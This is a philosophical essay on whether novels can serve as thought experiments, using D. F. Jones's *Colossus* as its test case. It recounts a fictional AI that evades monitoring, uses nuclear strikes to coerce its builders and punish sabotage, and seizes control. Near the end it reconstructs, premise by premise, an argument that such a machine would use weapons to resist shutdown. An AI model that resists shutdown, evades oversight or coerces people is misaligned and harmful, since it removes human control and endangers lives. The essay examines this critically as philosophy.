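# What a novel about rogue AI can show: theories of thought experiments applied to fiction

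## Novels, thought experiments and evidence

In a thought experiment, a person reasons about a particular imagined case to confirm or disconfirm a general claim. Physics has Schrödinger's cat, which shares a steel chamber with a flask of poison and an atom that may or may not decay. Ethics has the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. Stuart, Fehige and Brown (2018) recount in *Thought Experiments* that the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted brought the term into philosophy in 1811, but that philosophers paid the subject little attention until the 1980s. Philosophers still disagree about how people can learn from an imagined case.

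Some philosophers extend the idea of a thought experiment to novels. Stuart, Fehige and Brown list *Animal Farm*, *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and *Middlemarch* among the works that readers might fruitfully treat as thought experiments, along with films such as *The Matrix*. If they are right, a novel about a rogue AI (an AI system that pursues its ends against its makers' wishes and resists correction) might give readers grounds for believing something about real machines, though it might only frighten them. D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, in which a computer that controls a nation's missiles takes over the world, is a good test case because so much of its plot follows from a single design decision.

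### What counts as a thought experiment

There is no agreed definition of a thought experiment. Stuart and colleagues advise starting from as broad a notion as possible, and they note that on an inclusive reading even planning a busy day might take several thought experiments. Every novel would qualify on that reading, so calling one a thought experiment would be uninformative. In the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler's narrower account, a person reasons about a particular set of circumstances, which they imagine rather than observe, to confirm or disconfirm a hypothesis or theory.

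The requirement of a particular case rules out most "what if" reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* (1996, revised 2023), counterfactual reasoning is too broad a category, because a thought experiment seems to need something palpable, as if the thinker were seeing or feeling what happens. The requirement of a purpose rules out daydreams and fantasies, which, as Stuart (2020) points out in *Thought Experiments*, do not aim at new knowledge or understanding. This requirement is also a problem for novels, because a novelist may have no hypothesis in mind.

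An old example has all three features. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined someone standing at the supposed edge of space and throwing a spear. If the spear flies on, that was not the edge. If it bounces back, something beyond the edge stopped it, and that thing takes up space. Either way there is no edge, so Lucretius concluded that space is infinite. He followed the typical steps of setting up a scene, letting it run, looking at what happens and drawing a conclusion. He was right about what the spear would do, but his conclusion does not follow. A circle has no edge and a finite length, and mathematicians have since learned to describe a three-dimensional space that is like a circle in this respect.

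Readers easily confuse two layers of a thought experiment, the imagined scenario and the text that describes it. Some theorists treat the text as a kind of user manual from which readers build a mental model. Readers can then examine the model for themselves, and may find that it behaves differently from the way the writer described. A reader of Jones's novel can therefore accept its whole setup, including the computer, the missiles and the politicians, and still reject what Jones makes happen next.

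### Galileo's falling stones

The case philosophers discuss most comes from Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), a dialogue in which Salviati speaks for Galileo and Simplicio defends Aristotle. In the passage, which Fowler reproduces in *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*, Salviati disputes Aristotle's rule that bodies fall at speeds proportional to their weight. Salviati quotes Aristotle as claiming that a hundred-pound iron ball falling from a hundred cubits (roughly fifty metres) lands before a one-pound ball has fallen a single cubit.

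Salviati first gets Simplicio to agree that each falling body has a definite natural speed. He then proposes that when a fast body is joined to a slow one, the slow one holds the fast one back and the fast one speeds the slow one up. Simplicio finds this "unquestionably right".

Now take a large stone that falls with a speed of eight and a small one that falls with a speed of four, and tie them together. By what Simplicio has just granted, the pair must fall at less than eight. But the pair is heavier than the large stone alone, so by Aristotle's rule it must fall at more than eight. Modern writers put this in letters. Let H be the speed of the heavy stone, L the speed of the light one, and H+L the speed of the two together (the plus sign stands for the string, not for addition). Then:

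- The drag of the slow stone on the fast one gives H > H+L.
- Aristotle's rule gives H+L > H.

They cannot both be true. The contradiction disappears if all three speeds are equal (H = L = H+L), which is what Salviati concludes for bodies of the same specific gravity, meaning the same weight for the same volume.

Simplicio at first objects that the small stone adds weight to the large one, and he cannot see how added weight could fail to add speed. Salviati replies that a stone presses on the one beneath it only while something holds the lower one up. In free fall the small stone comes down as fast as the large one and so cannot press on it, just as a pursuer cannot run a lance into a man who is fleeing at the same speed. A third speaker, Sagredo, says he has tested this and found that a cannon ball of a hundred pounds or more, dropped from two hundred cubits, lands less than a span ahead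 of a half-pound musket ball. Salviati, however, claims to prove his point "even without further experiment".

Heck (2013), answering a reader's question about Galileo's falling stones, suggested that the case uncovers a contradiction among views people already hold but establishes nothing positive by itself. Someone could deny, for instance, that tying the stones together connects them in the way the argument needs. Heck seems right that the case doesn't establish a positive law by itself. To get from "Aristotle's rule clashes with the drag assumption" to "all such stones fall equally fast", a reader must also make the reasonable assumption that nothing except weight could make stones of the same material fall at different speeds. The argument against Aristotle is therefore stronger than the argument for the new law. El Skaf (2018), in *The function and limit of Galileo's falling bodies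 thought experiment*, argues that the modern debate ignores the history of the case and so misrepresents what Galileo was using it for.

### The puzzle, and five answers to it

Even with these reservations, Simplicio now has good reason to give up his false belief about stones, though nobody dropped one during the argument. If learning something new about the world takes new information, where did the information come from? The physicist Pierre Duhem held that thought experiments were no substitute for real ones and, on the usual reading, wanted them out of science altogether. Ernst Mach, a physicist and philosopher of the same period, believed that they draw on a store of "instinctive knowledge" that people have picked up from past experience. Mach's suggestion explains part of the case well. Simplicio already believed that slow things drag on fast ones before Salviati made his argument,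 presumably because he had spent years watching things move.

The main theorists disagree about what thought experiments can show and how. James Robert Brown holds that a few, including one of Galileo's, give a priori knowledge of nature, meaning knowledge that does not rely on observation. John D. Norton holds that every thought experiment is an argument, sometimes a disguised one, and that its picturesque details add nothing to its logic. Gendler (1998) argues in *Galileo and the indispensability of scientific thought experiment* that reasoning about imagined particulars can justify conclusions that a straightforward argument from the same information could not. Catherine Elgin holds that a fiction can exemplify a feature, meaning that it both has the feature and draws attention to it, as a fabric swatch does with its colour. Daniel Dennett calls many philosophical thought experiments "intuition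 pumps", stories that produce a strong intuition in favour of a thesis, and warns that people often abuse them unintentionally.

Only Elgin's theory is mainly about works of art. The others developed around physics and philosophy, where the imagined cases are a paragraph or two long, and it takes some work to see what those theories imply about a 246-page book.

### What evidence is

A person's credence in a claim is their degree of confidence in it, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Evidence is whatever should change a reasonable person's credence once they learn it, and its evidential force is the size of the change it should make. The likelihood ratio measures that force. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. A ratio above one should raise the credence, a ratio below one should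 lower it, and a ratio of exactly one should leave it unchanged.

A wet pavement is evidence of rain, but it is much weaker evidence on a street that a cleaning truck sprays every morning, because the pavement there would probably be wet anyway. People tend to ask how well the evidence fits a claim and forget to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

Evidential force is how far a text should shift a reader's credence, which may differ from how far it does. A vivid book may shift a reader's credence a long way without providing any evidence, and readers may be unmoved by strong evidence in a dull report.

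Galileo's case does not quite fit the definition, since Simplicio learns no new fact about any stone. He does learn that two of his beliefs conflict, and a reasonable person who learns this must become less confident in at least one of them. So a thought experiment can count as evidence for someone who has not yet thought the matter through. But the philosopher of science James McAllister, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that thought experiments have evidential significance "only historically and locally", where people accept the premises that give them that significance. If Simplicio had refused to grant that a slow stone drags on a fast one, Salviati could not have shown him that his beliefs conflict.

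### The plot of *Colossus*

Dennis Feltham Jones (1918–1981) was a British writer. *Jones, D F*, his entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, cautiously repeats a claim that he served as a Royal Navy commander throughout the Second World War. His first novel, *Colossus*, came out in London in 1966 and in the United States in January 1967.

The scientist Charles Forbin has led the building of Colossus, a computer inside the Rocky Mountains that will run the nuclear defence of the United States of North America. The President is eager to give it control of the missiles because he expects an unemotional, impregnable machine to make the world safer, but Forbin has doubts. Nobody can reverse the decision, because once the machine is running, "no human being can touch Colossus", a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1967). Colossus soon announces that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian,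 and asks to communicate with it. The request worries Forbin because, according to a summary by the publisher Hachette Australia, the computer he built should not be able to ask. Both governments allow the link. The machines exchange mathematics and then scientific theories beyond human knowledge, too fast for either side to monitor, and the two leaders, afraid for their military secrets, cut the connection. Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and both refuse to intercept the missiles until the link is restored. The leaders give way, but thousands of people die. The joined machines now rule. They keep Forbin under constant watch, aim both arsenals at the rest of the world and order the death of Kupri, the scientist who created Guardian. Forbin's colleagues try to disable the warheads during routine maintenance, but Colossus detects the sabotage, detonates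 a warhead in its silo and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. It tells Forbin that he will come to respect and even love it. He answers "Never!", and the book's last word is "Never?"

Dellinger (2019), in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*, gives the same outline of the ending, in which the sabotage fails, Los Angeles is gone, and Forbin is a captive spokesman. He also reports an exchange about the uses of fiction, in which a worried colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists and Forbin replies that it should be required reading for everyone else.

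Dellinger sets the story in the second half of the twenty-second century, but a passage in the novel implies that the Tunguska explosion of 1908 took place about ninety years earlier, which would put the story in the 1990s. The date hardly matters for judging what the story can teach about machines and weapons. Whether to include the sequels matters more. Jones wrote two, with a sect that worships Colossus and Martians who want Earth's oxygen. In Dellinger's account, the third book ends with Colossus remaining the guardian of humanity until people can guard themselves. A reader who took the whole trilogy as one scenario would have a somewhat more favorable view of the machine. The claims that follow rest on the 1966 novel alone.

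### Three claims to test

The book might leave a reader worried about any of three claims. The *possibility claim* is that a machine built to defend a state could take control from its builders. The *conditional claim* is that if a state gives a machine sole and irrevocable control of its weapons, the machine will use them to stop anyone from switching it off. The *forecast claim* is that something like this will probably happen.

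A single good case is enough for the possibility claim. The philosopher Roy Sorensen argues that thought experiments typically work by refutation, and one of his two types takes a statement that rules something out and shows that the thing is possible. Here the statement would be that a machine a state builds for its own defence must stay under its builders' control. Jones's story need only avoid contradicting itself to show that the takeover is logically possible. The claim that a machine could take over becomes interesting when "could" means that engineers might really build such a machine, and the story's consistency does not settle that.

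The conditional claim covers every state that hands over its weapons in this way, while *Colossus* describes only two, both fictional. The claim could be true even if no government ever does this. It also simplifies the plot. The machines fire their first missiles to restore a broken link, and Colossus destroys Los Angeles to punish people for tampering with warheads. Switching a machine off is more drastic than cutting its link or tampering with its warheads, so a reader has to assume that a machine that kills over a lost connection would also kill to keep running. That assumption seems fairly safe for Colossus, but the novel gives less support for it when applied to real machines.

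The forecast claim is the loosest in its wording and the hardest to support. "Probably" means a credence above one half, but "something like this" leaves room for argument about what would count, and the claim sets no date. Its truth depends as much on how governments behave as on how machines do. It can never deserve more credence than the possibility claim, because whatever happens must have been possible, but it can deserve far less. Someone who is nearly certain of the possibility claim and inclined to accept the conditional one can still think the forecast very unlikely, perhaps because she doubts that any government would build a weapons system it could not switch off.

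## Deciding whether a novel works as a thought experiment

A theory of thought experiments can help with *Colossus* only if the novel is a thought experiment or contains one. Jones stated no hypothesis, and he wrote a whole book, while Galileo presented his thought experiment in a few exchanges about falling stones. Philosophers who argue over whether such books qualify are usually interested in the larger question of whether people can learn from fiction at all.

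Literary cognitivists hold that fiction can give readers knowledge or understanding of the real world, and that it is valuable partly for that reason. An obvious difficulty for this view is that most of what a novelist describes never happened. But Schrödinger's cat never existed either, and few philosophers hold that against the thought experiment. Vidmar's *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction* traces how several cognitivists have used this comparison. If people can learn from one kind of made-up story, they aren't prevented from learning from a novel just because it is made up.

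### The case for the comparison

Noël Carroll (2002) points out that philosophers constantly reason with invented examples and counterexamples, and that these teach people by getting them to use concepts they have already mastered. People see that something they already knew bears on a question they had not connected it with, and Carroll counts this as a gain in knowledge even though they learn no new fact. *Colossus* can do this. A reader probably knows that a threat of retaliation is more convincing when nobody can call it off, and certainly knows that people make mistakes they later need to undo, but she may never have connected the two until Jones's President hands over the missiles.

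David Davies asked in *Thought Experiments and Fictional Narratives* (2007) whether understanding a thought experiment is like understanding a story. According to Vidmar, Davies holds that readers of fiction may gain facts, a grasp of general principles, new categories for sorting experience, or a sense of what a situation feels like from the inside. For facts and feelings, they need either a reason to trust the author or their own familiarity with the matter, but they can check principles and categories themselves. They build a mental model of the story using a great deal of knowledge about the world that they have never put into words, and so they test the story as they read. Davies says that what matters is "reliability in the reader", not in the author.

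Davies's account is awkward for a novel about a machine, because it gives readers of *Colossus* much better grounds for trusting their conclusions about Forbin and the President than their conclusions about Colossus. Readers have spent their lives among nervous bosses, rivals who keep secrets and people who give way under threat, so they are good judges of whether two governments would cut a link they could not monitor. They have no comparable experience of a machine that invents new physics, and neither did anyone in 1966.

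Peter Swirski, in *Of Literature and Knowledge* (2007), also attributes fiction's power to teach to its thought experiments, but he limits the claim to some novels. He thinks historical novels teach history much as historians do. Plumer, in *Can literary fiction be suppositional reasoning?*, objects that a reader who knew no history could not tell which parts the novelist had invented, so only historians can settle the matter. Swirski's restriction still seems right, even if Plumer's objection to his example succeeds.

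Vidmar looks for a rule for deciding which novels count as thought experiments. She starts from Davies's description of a scientific thought experiment as a short narrative about a procedure that nobody has carried out, and that usually nobody could. Readers imagine the procedure to work out what would happen. Realist novels do not fit this description because their authors tried to portray a real society accurately. Science fiction, utopias and dystopias fit best, since a reader can only make sense of them by imagining something she knows has not happened. Vidmar's examples include *Brave New World* and *1984*, and *Colossus* belongs with them.

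Plumer (2020), in *Is There Such a Thing as Literary Cognition?*, adopts a strict version of literary cognitivism from the philosopher Mitchell Green, on which fiction must give knowledge in a way that depends on its being fictional. Plumer argues that *Brave New World* may fail this test because, for all anyone knows, such a society will exist one day, and supposing something that may come true is not distinctively fictional. The same applies to *Colossus*, in which a state gives a machine control of its missiles. An analyst could put the same supposition in a memo, and if readers learn something by thinking it through, they did not need the novel. This should worry cognitivists, who want to give literature the credit. It doesn't matter if you only want to know whether *Colossus* is evidence about machines, because the novel is no weaker as evidence if a memo would have worked as well.

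### Egan's three differences

David Egan (2016) accepts that people can use a work of fiction in a thought experiment, but denies that this helps the cognitivist, because people engage so differently with novels and thought experiments.

People use thought experiments to make arguments. Plumer quotes Egan as saying that the purpose of a thought experiment "is exhausted in making or contributing to an ...", so someone who remembers how it runs has no reason to reread it. A reader may draw an argument against Stalinism from *Animal Farm*. Egan holds that refuting this argument would at best refute a claim she came to consider because she read Orwell, and would not discredit the book. *Colossus* supports his view. If someone proved that no government would ever accept a weapons system without an off switch, the forecast claim would fail, but the novel would be just as good. The possibility,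 conditional and forecast claims are the reader's own, and she has to defend them.

Egan also thinks that people read thought experiments in strongly allegorical terms. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's famous case, someone wakes up connected to a violinist who will die without the use of their body. The case is about pregnancy and abortion, and readers take less interest in the violinist than they would in a character in a novel. *Colossus* falls somewhere in between. Anyone who draws the conditional claim from it has already made Colossus stand for any machine with sole control of a state's weapons, and Forbin for whoever builds one. But Thomson decided what the violinist stands for, whereas Jones left his readers to choose. It is natural to read the novel as a warning about rogue AI, but Colossus could as easily stand for the nuclear arsenal itself, or for a dictator whom frightened people put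 in power. McComb (2020), in *Thought Experiments & Literary Learning*, counts this freedom of interpretation among the ways in which stories differ from thought experiments, along with their greater complexity.

Finally, people criticise novels and thought experiments in different terms. Plumer, following Egan, notes that the simplicity and precision that make a thought experiment good tend to make a story bad. Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, adds that nobody judges a thought experiment by its prose, and that its characters, if it has any, are often stock figures. A reviewer of *Colossus* might find Forbin wooden, which would be a flaw in the novel but wouldn't affect the conditional claim. An engineer might point out that the missiles would need human crews, which is a flaw in the scenario that most readers wouldn't notice.

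The differences Egan describes are real, and they make reading a novel a different activity from running a thought experiment. But a reader can still put the book down and run a thought experiment on its plot.

### No evidence, no argument, only banalities

According to *Engaging with Works of Fiction* (2019), Carroll sorted critics' older objections to cognitivism about fiction into three: that novels provide no evidence for their general claims, that they contain no arguments, and that any truths in them are banal.

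The simplest complaint is about evidence. The philosopher Harold discusses William Styron's novel about Nat Turner, who led a slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831. Styron did careful research, but few facts about Turner survive and he also invented material, so a reader cannot tell which parts are true without consulting historians. Peter Lamarque says of the general claims readers find in fiction: "The novel does not prove the claim, at best it illustrates it."

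Fisher, in *In defence of fictional examples*, replies that invented cases can sometimes establish that something really occurs. His main example comes from Miranda Fricker, who used *To Kill a Mockingbird* to introduce testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads people to give a speaker's word less credit than it deserves. Harper Lee made up the trial, but her story reflects race relations that readers know existed, and they recognise that many real people suffered the same wrong. Fisher requires that real circumstances constrain the story in the relevant respects, and that readers have reason to believe they do.

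A sceptic could object that the reader is relying entirely on what she already knows of American history, and that the novel only reminds her of it. Carroll could accept that, since on his view people learn from fiction by connecting things they already know. Either way, *Colossus* meets Fisher's condition only in part. Jones could draw on a real nuclear standoff between two secretive powers, but no machine like Colossus existed for him to be faithful to.

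Green answers the complaint that novels contain no arguments by reading *Brave New World* as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes an assumption by deriving something unacceptable from it. The assumption is that a society organises itself as hedonistic utilitarianism dictates, for the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. People there would lose their freedom of thought and expression and the ability to reflect critically on their surroundings. Life would be intolerable to everyone except those who had already lost the capacity to mind. Such a society is therefore unacceptable, and hedonistic utilitarianism is wrong about how to achieve happiness. The argument is decent, but Green had to interpret the novel to find it. Plumer explains why this will usually be so. A novelist who set out the argument openly would be didactic, which is a fault in fiction, so readers can reach any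 overall argument in a good novel only through interpretation, which may be mistaken.

The charge of banality comes from Jerome Stolnitz (1992). *The Two-Fold Cognitive Value of Fiction's Imaginative Aspect* quotes his attempt to state the truth in *Pride and Prejudice*: "stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart". He found this "pitifully meagre" for one of the world's great novels. A reader who summarizes *Colossus* in the same way gets something like "do not build a weapon you cannot switch off", which she probably knew already. The conditional claim is more interesting, because it is far from obvious that a machine built to protect people would kill them to keep itself running. However, the book gives less support to its more interesting claims.

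Peter Kivy makes a more modest claim for novels. He calls a novel's theme a "live hypothesis", one that a reader regards as a serious candidate for belief even if she does not yet believe it. Vidmar likewise argues that hypotheses have cognitive benefits of their own. Ordinary readers plainly do wonder afterwards whether a theme holds in real life, though Lamarque and his co-author Stein Haugom Olsen would say that its truth is no concern of literary appreciation. Kivy's defence of reading novels is sensible, but it concedes a lot, because a hypothesis that deserves testing is not yet evidence. Someone who defends *Colossus* only in this way accepts that it should direct people's attention more than change their credences.

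### The author decides what happens

Galileo's reader can work out the contradiction in Aristotle's rule for herself, so if Salviati had said that the tied stones would float upwards, she could have seen that he was wrong. But Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union because Jones wrote that it did. Nobody observed the launch or derived it from anything, so the reader can't check it in the same way.

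A pattern that the philosopher Sören Häggqvist (2009) proposed for thought experiments, which Uckelman discusses, helps to locate the trouble. Call the scenario C, the theory under attack T, and the result that T predicts W. Then:

1. C is possible.
2. If T is true, then W would happen if C did.
3. W would not happen if C did.
4. So T is false.

For the possibility claim, let T be the theory that a machine a state builds for its own defence must stay under its builders' control. W is then the builders keeping control. It is less clear what to put into C. If C includes the takeover, it is trivially true that the builders would lose control, but the reader has no reason to grant that C is possible, because that is what is in dispute. If C includes only the set-up, with the sealed machine in charge of the missiles, she can easily grant that it is possible. But the argument then depends on the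 premise that the builders would lose control, and her only source for that premise is Jones.

Uckelman thinks Häggqvist's pattern is a poor model of fiction, because novelists are not usually trying to derive a contradiction. She defends fiction by treating the process of writing it as a form of argument. A writer asks "what if?" and works out the consequences, as a philosopher does. The writer need not justify the starting point, but after that may use only "allowed" means. Each action has to follow from motives the characters already have, so that readers can find the reasons for it in earlier pages. Tolkien, for example, sends Gandalf along with the Fellowship from the beginning instead of introducing him just in time to defeat the Balrog. The antagonists' moves work like objections in a philosophy paper.

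If she is right, an author who plays fair is not completely free to decide what happens. Some of Jones's plot meets her standard well. A reader who wonders why nobody simply disables the warheads sees Forbin's colleagues try it and fail. Fisher makes a related point in favour of novels. The ticking-bomb case, in which torturing a suspect is the only way to find a bomb in time, misleads people because it leaves out that torture is a bad way to get true information. Novels have room for such complications, and Jones included some, though he also decided that the sabotage would fail.

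His plot is weakest when Colossus asks for a link to Guardian, which starts the trouble. The whole story depends on the machine having an ability its builder never intended, and a skeptic would want that ability explained.

Fair play also has limits as a guide to the truth. Uckelman argues that what writers discover about how people react carries over to the real world, because "human nature remains human nature" in an imaginary one. Plumer similarly argues that readers intuitively grasp the principles of human nature, so a story they find believable must get most of them right. These arguments apply to the President but not to Colossus, because readers know no "machine nature" well enough to notice when a novelist gets it wrong. They are likely to rely on human nature instead, in which case they will find Colossus most believable when it behaves like a jealous human ruler.

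### Running the thought experiment inside the novel

A middle position is that a novel like *Colossus* contains a thought experiment, which the reader must extract and run, but is not one itself. Sometimes the novelist has already extracted it. In Dostoevsky's *Demons*, which McComb discusses, Kirillov asks the narrator to imagine a stone the size of a house hanging over his head, then asks whether it would hurt if it fell on him. The narrator agrees that a big enough stone would cause no pain. Kirillov answers that anyone who stood under it would still be very afraid of the pain. The characters run this thought experiment themselves in less than a page, whereas readers of *Colossus* have to assemble theirs from the whole plot.

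Philosophers disagree about whether to call the novel itself a thought experiment. Nenad Miščević classes both fiction and thought experiments as "imaginative enactments in thought" but denies that novels are thought experiments proper. Davies replies in *Miščević On Thought Experiments* that some novels qualify under Miščević's own definition. Catherine Elgin says that works of fiction are thought experiments. The label makes little difference to the evidence, since the reader has to do the same work either way.

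Plumer takes an example from Magdalena and Brendan Balcerak Jackson that shows what the work involves. A human cannonball has injured himself by landing on the stage lighting. He asks himself whether he would have landed in the net if the lights had been higher, pictures the flight with the lights moved up, and concludes that he would have. The Balcerak Jacksons count this as reasoning because he reaches an answer that was not in the question, and because it makes sense to ask him for his grounds.

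A reader can do the same with *Colossus*. She can stop when the two leaders cut the link and ask what the machine would do next. It might log a fault and wait, or keep asking for the link for years. To conclude that it would launch missiles, she has to assume that it treats the link as necessary to its task and that nothing in its design forbids it to attack people to get what it needs. She can stop again when the missiles are in the air and the machines will intercept them only if the leaders restore the link. Most readers will conclude, without Jones telling them, that the leaders would give way.

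A reader who runs the scenario this way starts with the author's word that a machine would fire and ends with a short list of assumptions under which it would. McComb and Egan would object that she learned this by using the novel, not by reading it as literature. Their objection is fair against cognitivism, but it does not weaken the assumptions or the inference she draws from them.

### Four questions to ask of a novel

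A reader can decide whether a novel contains a usable thought experiment by asking:

1. Can she describe the set-up without mentioning the outcome?
2. Which general claim does the outcome bear on?
3. If she stops before the outcome, can she work it out from things she has reason to believe?
4. Where the outcome depends on how the world is, did real conditions constrain the author?

The set-up of *Colossus* can be stated in one sentence: a state gives a computer control of its missiles, seals it off so that nobody can touch it, and then learns that its enemy has a similar machine.

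The outcome is relevant to the possibility claim and the conditional claim, but not to the forecast claim, because Jones just assumes that a government gives up control of its weapons. Uckelman's rule lets a novelist leave that starting point unjustified, but without a justification a forecaster has no basis for a prediction.

The reader can work out for herself what the leaders would do, but she can predict the machine only by adding assumptions about its aims and limits, and Jones's word is not a reason to believe those assumptions. Even the claim that the story is possible needs more care than a smooth read suggests, since Plumer warns that fictions that seem possible are often impossible.

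Real conditions constrained the politics in Jones's *Colossus*, but he imagined the machine almost entirely. The novel therefore works as a thought experiment about the possibility claim. It can also work for the conditional claim if the reader writes down the missing assumptions about the machine and finds support for them outside the novel.

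## Rewriting the plot as an argument: Norton's view

John D. Norton treats every thought experiment as an argument in disguise, so he thinks anyone who has listed its premises and checked its reasoning knows how well it supports its conclusion. He makes this claim only for science, though he expects it to carry over to other subjects. A reader can apply it to *Colossus* by writing down the assumptions behind the machine's behaviour and separating what Jones made up from what there is reason to believe.

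### Norton's two theses

Norton, in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, argues as an empiricist, someone who thinks that people learn about the world only through experience. Imagining an experiment gives nobody a new experience, so any knowledge of nature that comes out of a thought experiment must have gone into it as a premise. Sometimes the premise is explicit, like a law of physics. Sometimes it is something that everyone takes for granted, such as that nobody has ever run into the edge of space. He defends two theses:

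- Thesis 1a: anyone can, in principle, reconstruct any thought experiment as an argument from stated or unstated assumptions, and its outcome deserves belief only as far as that argument justifies it.
- Thesis 1b: a person who performs a thought experiment is actually carrying out an argument, though she may skip steps and leave premises unsaid.

Norton gives two reasons for 1a. The first is that pure thought can't create knowledge, except perhaps of logical truths, so it can only transform what a person already knows. The result counts as knowledge only if the transformation preserves truth, as a deductive argument does, or probably preserves it, as a good inductive argument does. Norton knows of no other way to do this. The second is that he has turned many thought experiments into arguments, including some that other philosophers thought nobody could convert. A single thought experiment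 that couldn't be converted would refute him, and he doesn't expect to find one.

Norton is more careful about 1b, which is partly a claim about psychology, and he concedes that a prudent philosopher might wait for psychologists to study it. But thought experiments reach people as words on a page and persuade them much as other writing does. He also thinks it would be a strange coincidence if thought experiments could establish exactly what arguments can establish without being arguments. He compares them to a clairvoyant whose revelations never go beyond what is in an old school yearbook, so that anyone would suspect she had read it.

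This comparison seems to prove less than he wants. Someone who adds on her fingers gets the same totals as someone who uses a calculator, but by a different process. A reader who wants to know whether *Colossus* is evidence can ignore 1b, because only 1a concerns what she is entitled to believe.

### A mark of success inside the text

In *On Thought Experiments*, Norton (2004) supports his view with what he calls the reliability thesis. It holds that if people can reliably gain knowledge from thought experiments, then those experiments must either be arguments, in a very broad sense, that justify their outcomes, or be reconstructible as such arguments.

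Norton reasons that thought experiments often go wrong, and that supporters of nearly every scientific theory, true or false, have found some in their favour. So people can't trust them as they might trust an oracle with a long record of correct predictions. Yet people have good reason to believe some of them, so he concludes that some mark must distinguish the good ones. A reader should be able to judge a thought experiment from its text alone, so the mark can't be something external, like Einstein's signature or a place on an approved list. The mark can't include every detail of the text either. When Newton imagined a spinning bucket of water to argue about motion, it made no difference whether the bucket was wood or leather.

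A good thought experiment therefore has a structure that makes it work and details that anyone may change. A logic, in the broadest sense, is just a system of such structures, with slots for the changeable content. The logic of thought experiments might be new and exotic, but scientists have used thought experiments for centuries, and Norton trusts that logicians would have noticed it by now. He admits that this isn't decisive, since the logicians may have been lazy or blind. His reasoning doesn't depend on empiricism. Even someone whose mind could see the laws of nature directly would need a way to tell when she was seeing them clearly.

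The part of Norton's view that is useful for a novel is its ban on external marks. Jones may have commanded ships in the war, but that is no reason to accept what he wrote about computers. A reader who thinks his service matters can add "Jones knew how military computers behave" to her list of premises, where she can see how doubtful it is.

### The rotating disk

Norton's model reconstruction is of a thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity around 1912. Einstein imagined measuring a spinning disk with small rods. Special relativity implies that a moving object shrinks along its direction of motion, and only in that direction. As an argument it runs:

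1. In Euclidean geometry (the ordinary school kind), the circumference of a disk is π times its diameter. (Premise)
2. The geometry of a disk that is not rotating is Euclidean. (Premise)
3. On a rotating disk, a rod that lies along a radius moves at right angles to its own length, so it does not shrink. (Premise)
4. A rod that lies along the rim moves in the direction of its own length, so it shrinks. (Premise)
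5. Therefore the measured circumference of the rotating disk is more than π times its measured diameter, because it takes more of the shortened rods to go round the rim. (From 2, 3 and 4)
6. Therefore the geometry of a rotating disk is not Euclidean. (From 1 and 5)

A reader can follow this argument without picturing the disk. Its information about the world comes from premises 3 and 4, which rest on special relativity and therefore on the experiments that support it. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can check those premises.

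### Four replies

Many philosophers think that a thought experiment has some further ingredient that an argument lacks, which Norton calls "factor X". He has four stock replies:

- Denial: thought experiments do not have the ingredient.
- Incorporation: arguments can have it too.
- Irrelevance: it has no effect on how well the thought experiment justifies its conclusion.
- Unreliability: nobody could use it reliably, because nobody can tell when it is working.

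To defend the claim that thought experiments are arguments, Norton needs denial or incorporation to succeed. Any of the four is enough to defend the more modest claim that the argument contains all the justification.

Norton thinks the vividness people usually praise in novels is irrelevant to whether the events could happen. He imagines an electric motor that turns a generator, which feeds current back to the motor, and a shiny brass meter that shows power left over. A reader can picture this in any amount of detail, but it violates the conservation of energy. Similarly, a reader of *Colossus* can picture the missile rising from its silo and the horror in the control room, but that does not bear on whether a real machine would fire.

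Norton uses incorporation to answer psychologists and philosophers who say that people reason by building mental models. If a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to the right of it, a person can picture all three and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. This works because the mental picture follows a general rule about space, and a general rule with slots for particular objects is a logic in Norton's sense. He would presumably treat the realistic complications in a long novel similarly. When Forbin's colleagues try to disable the warheads and fail, the reader can add a premise to the argument about how hard sabotage would be.

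The hardest factor to dismiss is a reader's feeling that this is what such a machine would do. Norton would reply that the feeling is unreliable. A person's sense of what her sister would do deserves some weight because the sister's behavior has often proved her right or wrong. Readers have no such record with machines like Colossus, as Davies's account suggested.

### *Colossus* in numbered steps

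The conditional claim is the best one to reconstruct, because it makes a definite prediction about the machine. The argument needs one supposition and five premises:

1. *Hand-over.* Suppose that a state gives a machine sole and irrevocable control of its weapons.
2. *Motive.* The machine has a task, and it acts against anything that would end its work on the task, including its own shutdown.
3. *Detection.* It notices an attempt to switch it off while it can still respond.
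4. *Leverage.* It judges, correctly, that firing the weapons or threatening to fire them is the surest way to stop the attempt.
5. *No restraint.* Nothing in its aims or design keeps it from using the weapons on people for this purpose.
6. Therefore this machine will use the weapons to prevent anyone from switching it off. (From 1 to 5)
7. *Typicality.* Any machine that a state puts in this position will resemble this one in motive, detection, leverage and lack of restraint.
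8. Therefore, if a state gives a machine sole and irrevocable control of its weapons, the machine will use them to prevent anyone from switching it off. (From 6 and 7)

The reasoning is sound enough. What matters is where each premise gets its support:

| Premise | What happens in the story | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-over | The President gives Colossus the missiles | The story, which only has to suppose it |
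| Motive | Colossus kills to restore its link to Guardian | Outside knowledge, in part |
| Detection | Colossus discovers the sabotage of the warheads | Outside knowledge, in part |
| Leverage | Both leaders give way | Outside knowledge |
| No restraint | Colossus destroys Los Angeles | Nothing |
| Typicality | Guardian behaves as Colossus does | Nothing |

Leverage is the best supported, because readers can work out for themselves that the leaders would give way. Detection is plausible because engineers would design a defence computer to notice interference, though people sometimes fool alarm systems. Motive gets some support from the general argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, but that argument does not depend on the novel.

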